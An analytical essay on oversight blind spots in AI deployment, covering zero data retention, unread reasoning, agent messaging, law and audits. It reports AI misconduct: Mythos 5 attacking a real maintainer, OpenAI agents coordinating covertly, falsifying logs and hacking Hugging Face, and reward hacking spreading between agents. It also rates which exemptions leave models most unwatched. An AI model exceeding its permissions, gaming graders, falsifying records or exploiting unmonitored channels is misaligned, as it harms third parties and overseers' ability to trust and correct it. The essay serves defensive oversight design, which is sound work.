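Messages between agents are usually easy to record in principle, because when one agent hands part of a job to another, the second receives the request as a prompt, and a log of its prompts will include the message. The record becomes incomplete when the agents belong to different companies or communicate through an outside service. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that outside services follow their own storage rules. One company may therefore keep its half of an exchange for 30 days while another deletes its half at once, and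 there may be no single overseer who can read the whole exchange. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many messages between agents it reviews.

Models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A company that keeps transcripts can store this reasoning with them, but there is far too much for people to read. At Anthropic, software does nearly all of the reading, and the roughly 50 records its researchers open each week must be a tiny fraction of the total.

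The reasoning is also exempt from grading. During training, software scores a model's work, and the scores shape its later behavior. Anthropic tries to keep the reasoning out of this scoring because a model that loses marks for what it writes there might learn to hide its real reasoning. Legal privilege protects frankness in a similar way, but it bars prosecutors from reading a client's letters to a lawyer. Anthropic's monitors may read the reasoning as long as it doesn't affect the score.

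Anthropic has repeatedly broken this rule by accident. thezvi quotes the company's estimates that the scoring had access to the reasoning in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and in 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. More than once, the company thought it had fixed the problem, then found further cases. These errors make the models' reasoning somewhat weaker evidence of what they were doing.

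Customers generally see only a reduced version of a model's reasoning, because AI companies don't want competitors to train models on the full version. A bank employee who investigates a warning may have less evidence than an Anthropic researcher would, even though the bank has the transcript.

### Laws that limit storage and laws that require it

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for a specific purpose. After that, the company must delete the data or make it anonymous. In many cases people can also demand that a company erase data about them. The regulation sets no fixed time limit, so a company can store prompts for security if it can show that it needs to, but it can't keep them just because they might be useful later.

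Article 12 of the EU's AI Act says that high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and check how the systems are working. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who gets a loan. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs each controls for at least six months, unless another law, especially data-protection law, says otherwise.

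An employer that uses an AI system to rank job applicants would have to keep the system's logs for six months under the Act, but an applicant's right to privacy might require it to delete some details sooner. The Act requires a record of events but does not say that the record must include every word the model read and wrote. The employer could probably comply while having a ZDR agreement with the AI company, as long as its own system recorded enough.

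None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. They will probably leave out much of what AI companies do in-house, because writing code is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Separate rules already require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents.

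American state laws focus on what developers disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers risks including catastrophic ones from using their own models in-house, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those in-house risks. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Such incidents can include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours.

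California's definition comes close to describing a model caught scheming. But a company can report only what it notices, and neither state requires developers to keep transcripts of everyday use. A developer that stores little may therefore report fewer incidents than a more careful competitor and look safer. The SEC had a similar problem with bankers' private phones, but it could fine the banks for failing to keep the messages.

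### Privacy for the models themselves

All these exemptions exist to benefit people and companies. Some philosophers have asked whether AI models might deserve consideration too. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims list surveillance, constraint, deception and alteration among the safety measures that would raise ethical questions if used on humans or other animals. They conclude that AI safety and AI welfare are in moderately strong tension, and recommend looking for measures that serve both where possible.

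The argument depends on whether a model can have interests, which nobody knows how to establish. Even if it can, privacy may not be one of them. People want privacy largely because others can embarrass, punish or exploit them, and because they need relief from being watched. A model might have no such need, or it might have one that its developers would struggle to recognise. thezvi worries that monitoring a model's reasoning could make it paranoid, and raises the possibility that it already contributes to signs of distress in one Claude model.

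Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects the whole approach. He argues that AI models are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he called protecting their welfare "very dangerous" because he thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

That is a reasonable concern about what developers teach their models, but it applies more to some ways of protecting them than to others. A company could let a model end an abusive conversation and still keep the full transcript. But if it promised never to read part of the model's reasoning, it would give up evidence it might later need. If models had a right to privacy, companies could also find such a promise harder to withdraw than ZDR, because that right, like a patient's right to confidential advice, would not lapse when monitoring became cheaper.

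## How much room an exemption would give a scheming model

AI companies leave much of what their models write unread. Four things would have to be true for scheming models to use such an exemption the way the Red Army Faction used its lawyers' circulars.

1. Some models would act against their developers if they had the chance.
2. They can tell when nobody is watching.
3. The exemption connects several instances, or lasts long enough for one instance to leave something for the next.
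4. What they arrange there can affect something outside it.

If any of these is false of an exemption, models can't use it to coordinate against the company. A single instance could still do harm there without any connection to other instances.

### The UK test of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a hacking exercise in which several models tried to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and that Claude Mythos 5 ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's general-release models have. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of the 122 runs. Nine of those ten were among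 Mythos 5's 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm.

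Mythos 5 had called the maintainer a "persona", meaning a character in the exercise. The attack would be less worrying if the model had really believed this, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether it had. They restarted the run from just before the attack, in a simulation without internet access, and added up to 16 notes to the model's summary of its earlier work. The notes indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With more than about four notes, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of bounds. But it still attacked in every rerun, even with all 16 notes. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 reruns.

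Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. All the clearly bad arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the model continue. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. They think the model was probably trying to finish the task AISI had set. This is serious misalignment, but it isn't scheming. Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainer, but nothing in their account suggests that it was also hiding its own aim from AISI or Anthropic.

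They then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four, including Mythos 5.1, did so in 1% or fewer.

Some earlier evidence is more reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

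There is therefore good evidence that some models will break rules, and risk hurting people, to finish a task, but much less evidence that any released model hides a lasting aim of its own from its developer.

### Cheating that spreads

Even if few models would misbehave by themselves, those few might lead others to misbehave too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that tested whether agents learn to cheat from each other. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, which it could pass only by cheating in a way its instructions forbade. It could instead submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

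Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a record of the code each teammate had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who saw these cheats still cheated.

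Granovetter's thresholds fit these results quite well. Of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 9% cheated when the record showed no accepted cheat, 86% when it showed one and 94% when it showed three. Roughly 9% therefore had a threshold of 0, meaning they needed no example, and another 77% had a threshold of 1, so a single example could lead most of the group to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

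Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater, and each agent saw only the code of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% of agents were cheating after the same number of rounds.

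Neither these experiments nor the UK test shows a hidden shared plan. Mythos 5 attacked the software project in a single run, with no other instances to help it. Vaid's agents copied each other's code without agreeing on anything, and the cheater's chat message recommending the cheat made no difference. The habit also did not always last, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on their next problem. But if many agents read a record that no person checks, one lapse could still lead to hundreds without any agent planning it.

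### A shared plan at OpenAI

The closest thing to a real conspiracy happened during tests at OpenAI, also in July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated it on site for two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible to solve in the intended way. It had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them discovered that they could leave messages in a system that supplied software to all of them. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them went on to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

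The agents mostly tried to find out how OpenAI's software graded the tasks so that they could trick it. They divided the work among themselves and took assignments from each other. Some risked failing their own tasks to run an experiment for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability would have managed.

The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, although the ones the investigators found were small and obvious tests. This was not a plot against OpenAI in the usual sense, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents wrote about fooling the marking software and never about fooling people. That is somewhat reassuring, but a false record also misleads any person who reads it.

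This channel was an unintended blind spot for OpenAI, like the trains and remote workshops where Polish workers talked before Solidarity. The incident therefore shows what connected instances can do together, but not whether they would have behaved the same way somewhere they knew was exempt.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is much weaker evidence. In widely shared posts, its agents seemed to found a religion and discuss talking where humans couldn't listen. But people could tell their agents what to post or pose as agents themselves. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site didn't check whether a poster was an AI. Models probably wrote many of the posts, but it is hard to tell which of the alarming ones they wrote without a person prompting them. Anyone could also read the site,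 so it wasn't a private place to plan.

### Knowing when nobody is watching

Models are not yet good at judging who is watching them. The agents at OpenAI worked out the answers to their tasks within hours and could have had full marks by submitting them. But they mistakenly thought the marking software would read their transcripts to check how they had got the answers, so they spent days preparing to deceive it. Mythos 5 made the opposite kind of mistake when it treated a real person as part of a simulation.

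Models may be getting better at recognising tests. In the 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, although it identified one 45% of the time when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for. The newer Claude models raised the possibility much more often and misbehaved much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether these models are better behaved or just better at noticing tests. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. Models can also mistake real use for a simulation. OpenAI found signs of a model doing this in 0.76% of the company's real in-house traffic.

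A model could correctly conclude that it is doing real work for a real customer, not being tested, and still not know whether anyone stores the conversation or what software scans it. People in East Germany knew which buildings were churches, but a model in the middle of a job often can't tell which of an AI company's public terms apply to the customer it is working for. This uncertainty makes exemptions less useful to a scheming model than they were to the historical groups, at least for now.

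### Copies compared with conspirators

The OpenAI incident gives a rough idea of how models compare with people at the six tasks of coordination. The most striking difference is in trust. Gabriel's recruiters had to worry that any man they approached might inform on them, and two people eventually did. At OpenAI, 533 agents were active on the message board while the attack was growing, and over 90% of them quickly joined in, though their reasoning showed they knew it wasn't allowed.

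One likely reason is that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of the same model. Copies share the same training, so if one is willing to take part in a conspiracy, most of the others probably are too, whereas in a conspiracy of a thousand people, any one of them might lose their nerve or go to the police.

Copies might even coordinate without exchanging messages. If every instance faces the same situation and reasons in the same way, each can predict what the others will do from what it is inclined to do itself. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 6 July, while dealing with a security problem, OpenAI wiped the system they used, which removed the group. By the end of 8 July, new agents that were very similar and faced similar tasks had created two new message boards, and the agent that started the larger board did not know about the other one.

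In Granovetter's crowd, people's thresholds ran from 0 to 99. A hundred copies of one model might all have a threshold close to 1. None would misbehave first, so an overseer could watch them for months and see only good behaviour, but the first lapse that the others saw could lead nearly all of them to join in. Real copies vary more, because their tasks differ and chance affects what a model writes.

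Similarity between copies can also help the overseer. If one copy of Claude Opus 5.5 reports a faulty test, the others probably will too. The overseer can also learn a lot about the rest by testing a few hundred copies, whereas the Stasi could learn very little about one citizen by studying another.

Copies of a model also don't necessarily have the same goal. Two copies that are each trying to get a high score for themselves may be rivals. The agents at OpenAI sometimes sacrificed their own scores, occasionally after a lot of pressure from other agents. Models from different companies are less alike and may be harder to unite.

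Software makes it easy to share information and pass on instructions, because a message can reach every instance at once without a courier such as Lynne Stewart. A message board also creates common knowledge, much as the airlines' fare list did. The agents found it harder to agree on a plan than to share information. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work from it, directly or through others. Even so, agents duplicated each other's work and sometimes came into conflict.

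Models are weakest at persisting over time. An instance normally keeps nothing after its session ends unless somebody has given it a place to save notes, and without memory a group cannot last. In one of Vaid's experiments, after seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's written notes, the figure was 39%.

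Plans seem to survive a handover better than a tendency to cheat does. At OpenAI, the agent that started the main board passed its findings to a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and the new agent went on to direct hundreds of others. This resembles Bobby Sands handing command to Brendan McFarlane. But early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and activity on the board fell sharply. The investigators think something outside the group shut them down, and a prison could not remove so many leaders so quickly.

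### Running the same moment again

AISI could also rerun Mythos 5 through the same situation with one detail changed, which no prison could do with a prisoner. A governor who wanted to know why Andreas Baader had ordered a hunger strike could question him, but couldn't put him back in his cell on the same morning with a different letter. Järviniemi and colleagues reran each of ten models 225 times, changing only how many notes each rerun included. They could then compare what a model said about an attack with what it did, whereas the Charleston court had only the testimony of frightened witnesses.

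This advantage is shrinking in some respects. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because it so often wrote that it was in a simulation. Investigators could not question the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

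Reruns also depend on stored records. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a stored transcript, and if AISI had agreed to delete that transcript, they would have had to guess what the model had seen. An exemption from storage therefore hurts an AI overseer more than it would hurt a prison, because the overseer loses both the evidence of what happened and the means to test why.

### Which exemptions give the most room

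A plan made in an exempt conversation hurts nobody unless something gets out, but overseers have been too confident that nothing could. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which the company's testing partner told Claude models that they had no internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. OpenAI's agents also reached Hugging Face without permission.

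The table compares the main kinds of AI exemption by four features that would make them useful to a scheming group. "Predictable" means a model could count on the exemption in advance. The ratings are rough, and any of them can change depending on how a company or customer sets up its systems.

| Exemption | Shared between instances | Lasting | Predictable | Connected to real-world actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
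| Customers' conversations that the AI company deletes or its staff can't read | No | No | Partly | Depends on the customer |
| Notes that agents save for later | Sometimes | Yes | Partly | Through later sessions |
| Messages between different companies' agents | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | Often |
| In-house work with no log or little review | Often | Often | Rarely | Yes |
| Models on other people's machines | If the operator connects them | If the operator allows it | Mostly | Depends on the operator |
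| Reasoning that developers keep out of grading | No | No | Mostly | Only through what the model does next |

In-house work looks the most dangerous because many instances may share the same files, a job can last for days, and the models act on the systems the company uses to build and monitor its other models. The unlogged Anthropic agent whose helper deleted other people's computing jobs had three of the four features, though it probably had no bad intention.

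Zero data retention has caused more public argument, but by itself it gives models little room to coordinate, because each conversation is separate and none of it is kept. It gives them more room if the customer also lets agents save notes that no human reads. An overseer who judges each exemption separately could miss such combinations.

Keeping a log makes a large difference even if people read very little of it. Suppose reviewers read a random 0.2% of records, and 1,000 instances take part in some forbidden project, each leaving one record. The chance that reviewers open at least one of those records is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Without a log, the chance is zero however many instances take part. Light sampling is therefore a fairly good way to catch a large group, though it would probably miss a single bad act. Reviewers also have to recognise what a record shows, and they may not.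 Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident because the model's reasoning made it sound acceptable.

Developers can probably exempt models' reasoning from grading with little risk, because monitors can still read it. This exemption also gives overseers some of their best evidence, since much of what they know about Mythos 5 and the agents at OpenAI comes from reasoning that the models had little incentive to disguise.

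### Grievances, missing cases and the Mamluks

Enslaved people and East German dissidents had strong reasons to resist, and nobody has shown that AI models have any. But a group can misuse an unwatched space without having a grievance. The currency traders had none, and a chance to make money was enough to bring them together. At OpenAI, similar tasks gave the agents a common aim. One researcher noted that training had taught them to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they helped each other so readily.

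Aims of this kind tend to end with the task. The agent that had directed much of the work seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once the attack looked useless for its own purposes. The sceptic therefore has a good case against expecting AI conspiracies to last for years, but a much weaker one against expecting any that last only a weekend.

The historical cases are also biased towards plots, so they cannot show how often an exemption leads to one. Published AI incidents have the same bias, but overseers of AI can sometimes count the uneventful cases too, which historians of slave revolts cannot do. After its first incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million stored transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan picked out. Anthropic found the four incidents it already knew about and nothing else as serious. The search could still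 have missed a plot that didn't involve internet access, and it covered only transcripts that Anthropic had stored.

The Mamluks' history raises a different doubt, about whether unwatched places matter much. They were slave-soldiers whom Muslim rulers bought as boys and trained for war. In the 1240s the Egyptian sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought about a thousand of them, mostly Turkic, and housed them on an island in the Nile. They helped defeat a French crusade while al-Salih was dying. When his son Turanshah took over and threatened to remove the senior Mamluks, they killed him in May 1250. Mamluks then ruled Egypt for 267 years.

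The Mamluks didn't need a gap in monitoring to act against Turanshah. Al-Salih had given them weapons, high positions and a shared barracks, and everyone at court knew it. Closer monitoring might have warned Turanshah, but he would still have needed soldiers to act on the warning, and the best soldiers in Egypt were the ones he had reason to fear. Similarly, an AI company could record every word its models write and still be in trouble if it had put them in charge of its security and its computers.

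The comparison is far from exact. The Mamluks had trained together for years and faced an immediate threat from a new ruler, while most model instances run for a few hours and never meet. A company can also shut down its models or go back to an older version, unless it has handed over the means to do so. But the Mamluk case is a good reason to look at what a model is allowed to do before looking at where it is allowed to talk. An unread conversation matters far less if the model can only answer questions than if it can change the company's own systems.

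## How an overseer can keep an exemption and limit its use

An overseer that leaves some messages alone can still spot-check the others. Suppose it reads each of the others with probability s, and a plan requires n of them that would reveal the plan to anyone who read them. The overseer misses all n with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, so it reads at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If a plan involves 20 telling messages, an overseer that reads a random 1% of all messages has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of them, and reading 5% raises that to 64%. Now suppose 18 of the 20 fall under an exemption that nobody ever checks. Reading 5% of the remaining messages gives the overseer only about a 10% chance of seeing one of the other two, and it would have to read about 40% to get back to 64%. Also reading 1% of the exempt messages would raise the 10% to about 25%, but then someone would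 be reading messages that the overseer had agreed to leave alone.

The formula assumes that the overseer picks each message independently. If it samples whole conversations instead, and all 20 messages belong to one conversation, a 5% sampling rate gives it only a 5% chance of seeing any of them, although the reader would then see the entire plan. The formula also assumes that readers recognise what they see. If they recognise a telling message only half the time, the 64% falls to about 40%, and if they always misunderstand that kind of message, reading more won't help. A reader may also open the message after the plan has succeeded.

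### What Chinese censors left alone

Some overseers read a great deal and deliberately tolerate most of it. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) studied what Chinese internet censors were trying to stop. Because the censors mostly read posts by hand after publication, the researchers' software could download posts from 1,382 websites before the censors reached them, and check later which had disappeared. The researchers collected 3,674,698 posts from the first half of 2011 on 85 topics, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular online game. They picked 127,283 of these posts at random for further analysis.

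Censors removed about 13% of posts overall. Topics the researchers had rated highly sensitive lost 24%, compared with 16% or 17% for the rest. Removal depended much more on whether people were discussing an event that might bring a crowd together. The researchers found 87 bursts of posts and compared the removal rate during each burst with the rate for the same topic at other times. When the event had potential for collective action, such as a riot or the arrest of a known organiser, the rate was 27 percentage points higher on average. During bursts about government policy or other news, it was slightly lower than usual.

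After Ai's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in the city of Fuzhou, the censors removed about 80% of posts, including those that supported the government. They removed only about 10% of posts on the one-child policy, corruption policy and food prices, whichever side the writer took. One blogger called the one-child policy brutal, and the post stayed up. But the censors took down posts claiming that iodised salt protected people from radiation, a rumour that had nothing to do with the state but had sent crowds to the shops. The exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, which they removed at high rates all the time.

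King and colleagues suggest that the Chinese government gains from tolerating complaints because it learns what people think of its policies. They describe the Chinese people as "individually free but collectively in chains".

The study could not measure what people were too frightened to write, or what software blocked before publication. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*, King's team also concluded in a second study that the government feared collective action more than criticism. Other researchers disagree. The political scientists Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued that much of the surviving criticism concerned policies on which the government had invited comments, and that censors were less tolerant of other criticism. Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller studied which users social media companies reported to the authorities,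 and found that who posted often mattered more than what they wrote. The original data also predate Xi Jinping's rise to power. The finding that censors are strictest about collective action has held up better than the claim that criticism makes no difference.

This selective tolerance worked well for the government but badly for many citizens. For example, censors removed angry posts about children poisoned by lead from battery factories because villagers were gathering to demand answers.

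An AI company could use the same distinction for a better purpose by letting a model complain or disagree without penalty, and investigating when several instances start dividing up work or passing on instructions that no person gave them. The company can learn about its model from complaints, and training them away might only teach the model to keep quiet. But watching for coordination would miss a single instance acting alone, as Mythos 5 did.

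### Recording contacts and sealing content

In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents but may withhold confidential exchanges with its lawyers. It must list what it withholds in a privilege log, usually with the date, sender, recipients and general subject. The log is a contact record of an exempt channel. If the log shows that a company copied a lawyer into hundreds of routine sales emails, the other side can ask a judge to check whether those emails really sought legal advice.

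An AI company could do something similar under zero data retention by recording when a customer used a model and which tools the model called, without keeping the text. For messages between agents, it could record which agent wrote to which and during which job. These records would probably have exposed the message boards at OpenAI, where any message between agents should have stood out, even unread. They are less useful when agents are supposed to talk to each other all day.

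Usage records can reveal sensitive information even without the conversations, such as that somebody consults a mental-health chatbot at three every morning. An overseer should therefore record less about private conversations and delete those records sooner.

If a contact record is not enough, the overseer can store the content but bar itself from reading it without a specific reason. American police can require an email company to keep a copy of a customer's account for 90 days, renewable for another 90, but they normally need a judge's warrant to read the messages. This prevents the customer from destroying the evidence while the police apply for the warrant, though it also means the company has to copy private mail before a judge has reviewed the case.

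A seal protects little if investigators can break it whenever they like. The overseer should write down in advance which reasons justify breaking it, and someone outside the investigation should decide whether one of them applies. In the new systems AI companies are building for business customers, the customer can hold the encryption key. When agents from two companies exchange messages, each company could seal its half under a shared reference number, so that an investigator with permission from both could reconstruct the conversation. Sealing is harder to justify for a person's private conversation with a chatbot, because the person may have agreed to talk only if the company kept no record.

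Like the currency traders' archived chats, sealed records are useless until something prompts an investigator to open them. Combining the two methods helps because an unusual contact record can justify opening the sealed text.

### Letting somebody else read

Sometimes an overseer has to read a document to find out whether it is exempt. When US prosecutors seize files from a lawyer, they often send them first to a filter team of agents and lawyers who are not working on the case. The team takes out the confidential legal advice and gives the prosecutors the rest.

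Defence lawyers object that the filter team works for the same government as the prosecutors. In 2019 a federal appeals court stopped one such team from reviewing a Baltimore law firm's emails. Agents had seized about 52,000 emails, and 99.8% of them were not to or from the client whose affairs had led to the search and did not mention that client's surname. The court held that deciding which emails were privileged was a job for judges. In 2018, after agents seized files from Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, a New York judge appointed a retired judge to sort through them. An outside reviewer like this is more independent, but slower and more expensive.

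Customers with zero data retention could use an independent reviewer too. A reviewer who owed confidentiality to several banks might notice the same odd behaviour at three of them, which no single bank's staff could do. A small separate team could review private conversations, with the power to report a serious danger and a duty to keep everything else confidential. The reviewer of messages between agents should not be a copy of a model that wrote them, though investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not avoid using such a reviewer.

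### Outside audits of AI companies

Customers and the public also need a way to check the overseers. An outside auditor can do this without publishing the companies' secrets, and the largest American developers have now agreed to hire one.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the accord at the White House on 29 September. Under it, each company should have controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator to check them again, and an independent board committee to oversee it all.

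The accord set no dates, but in December the companies agreed to hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Trump called the accord morally binding, but a company would break no law if it hired an auditor by the deadline and gave it little to do.

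From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to pay for an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is not much for companies of this size. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, regards the audit as the main difference between this law and those of California and New York.

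To keep the auditor independent, the law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But the developer still pays the auditor, as companies do for audits of their accounts, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

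The complete audit report works as a sealed record, since the developer must keep it for as long as the model is in use plus five years while the public sees only a redacted copy. The bill's Senate text, published by the Illinois General Assembly, allowed redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and required the developer to describe and justify them as far as it safely could. It also required the auditor to describe the kind of information it had reviewed, which would help readers tell whether the auditor had looked where the company's own monitors do not.

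An audit of this kind mostly checks whether a company did what it said it would do. If a company's published safety framework allows unlogged work on sensitive computers, an auditor could still find full compliance. Auditors would be more useful if they listed every exemption, estimated how much of the company's traffic each one covers, and planted harmless test cases to see whether any reached a human reviewer.

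### Giving an exemption an end date

Financial regulators sometimes grant exemptions that expire. In 2018 new European rules made many fund managers pay brokers separately for investment research. American brokers that accepted such payments risked having to register as investment advisers, which would have brought extra duties and more supervision. The SEC's staff told them they could accept these payments for 30 months without registering. In 2019 the staff extended the exemption to July 2023, then let it lapse.

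The extension shows how easily a temporary exemption can continue, since the people who benefit have good reason to ask for more time. But someone at least had to decide again whether to allow it. If the "internal use" label that kept Anthropic's biological-weapons filters off for contractors had expired after 60 days, an employee would have had to renew it and might have asked why so many people had it.

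Developers could grant zero data retention for one model at a time and review it when the next, more capable model comes out. Anthropic's current exception for its most capable models is meant to last until its new monitoring system is ready, which is a weaker limit than a date because software projects often run late. When engineers switch off logging between agents to fix a fault, it could restart automatically at the end of the day. For private conversations, a company should apply any change in terms only to new conversations, because people have already spoken under the old terms.

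A scheduled review also lets an overseer decide calmly how much confidentiality to allow. That is better than deciding in a crisis, as West Germany did when it cut RAF prisoners off from their lawyers during a kidnapping.

### Limiting what can follow from a private exchange

Accountants have long had to guard against fraud by employees whose conversations they can't hear. They advise companies to separate duties, so that a clerk who enters an invoice cannot also approve the payment. The clerk may have lunch with a dishonest supplier, but can't send the supplier any money without a second person's approval. Auditors can test whether a company separates these duties without knowing what the clerk and the supplier discussed.

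This approach keeps all of the privacy and doesn't rely on promises like those Abdel Rahman's lawyer signed and broke. The 1994 settlement with the airlines worked similarly, because it left their fare list public but made it riskier to use the list to propose price rises.

A bank with zero data retention could let a model draft payments but require an employee to release them. A chatbot consulted in private can often do its job without being able to send email or spend money. A message from one agent should never give another permission to do something the recipient's instructions forbid. At OpenAI, agents took assignments from each other, so an overseer who checked only what people had told each agent would have misjudged what it would do.

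Auditors warn their clients that separation of duties fails if the requester and the approver collude. The danger is greater when both are copies of one model, because the approver may repeat the requester's mistake. A human approver helps only if they have time to read the requests, and someone who approves 400 an hour is probably not reading them.

Limits on action also make the model less useful. An agent bought to finish a job overnight loses much of its value if it has to wait until morning for permission. The limits therefore make most sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records, moving large sums or changing the monitoring.

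### What closing an exemption costs

An overseer could avoid most of these complications by closing the exemption and reading everything. Everyone would lose privacy, including people who had done nothing wrong, and some would stop saying or looking up things they had every right to. The legal scholar Jon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after June 2013, when newspapers revealed how much internet traffic the US government was collecting. Reading these articles is legal, and most of the readers were presumably students or people following the news. Similarly, a nurse might decide not to ask a chatbot whether a colleague's mistake is serious enough to report.

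Reading more also produces mostly false alarms, because serious misuse is rare. Suppose a company screens a million conversations a day, ten of which are dangerous. Its software catches all ten and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. That produces about 1,000 false alarms a day, so about 99% of the conversations that reviewers open will be harmless. After seeing so many harmless cases, reviewers may start to dismiss the real ones.

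A stricter rule can leave an overseer knowing less than before, because some of the activity will move elsewhere, as several cartels' meetings did after the lysine case. For example, a hospital that won't let an AI company store its prompts can download a model and run it on its own computers. The company then loses even the automatic screening it had under zero data retention.

Stored records create their own risks, such as hacking and abuse by insiders. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen records of background checks on 21.5 million people. It had collected the records to decide whom it could trust with secrets, and they covered applicants' finances, relatives and foreign contacts. In 2013 the inspector general of the National Security Agency listed twelve cases in ten years in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance powers, in some cases to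 spy on partners or former partners.

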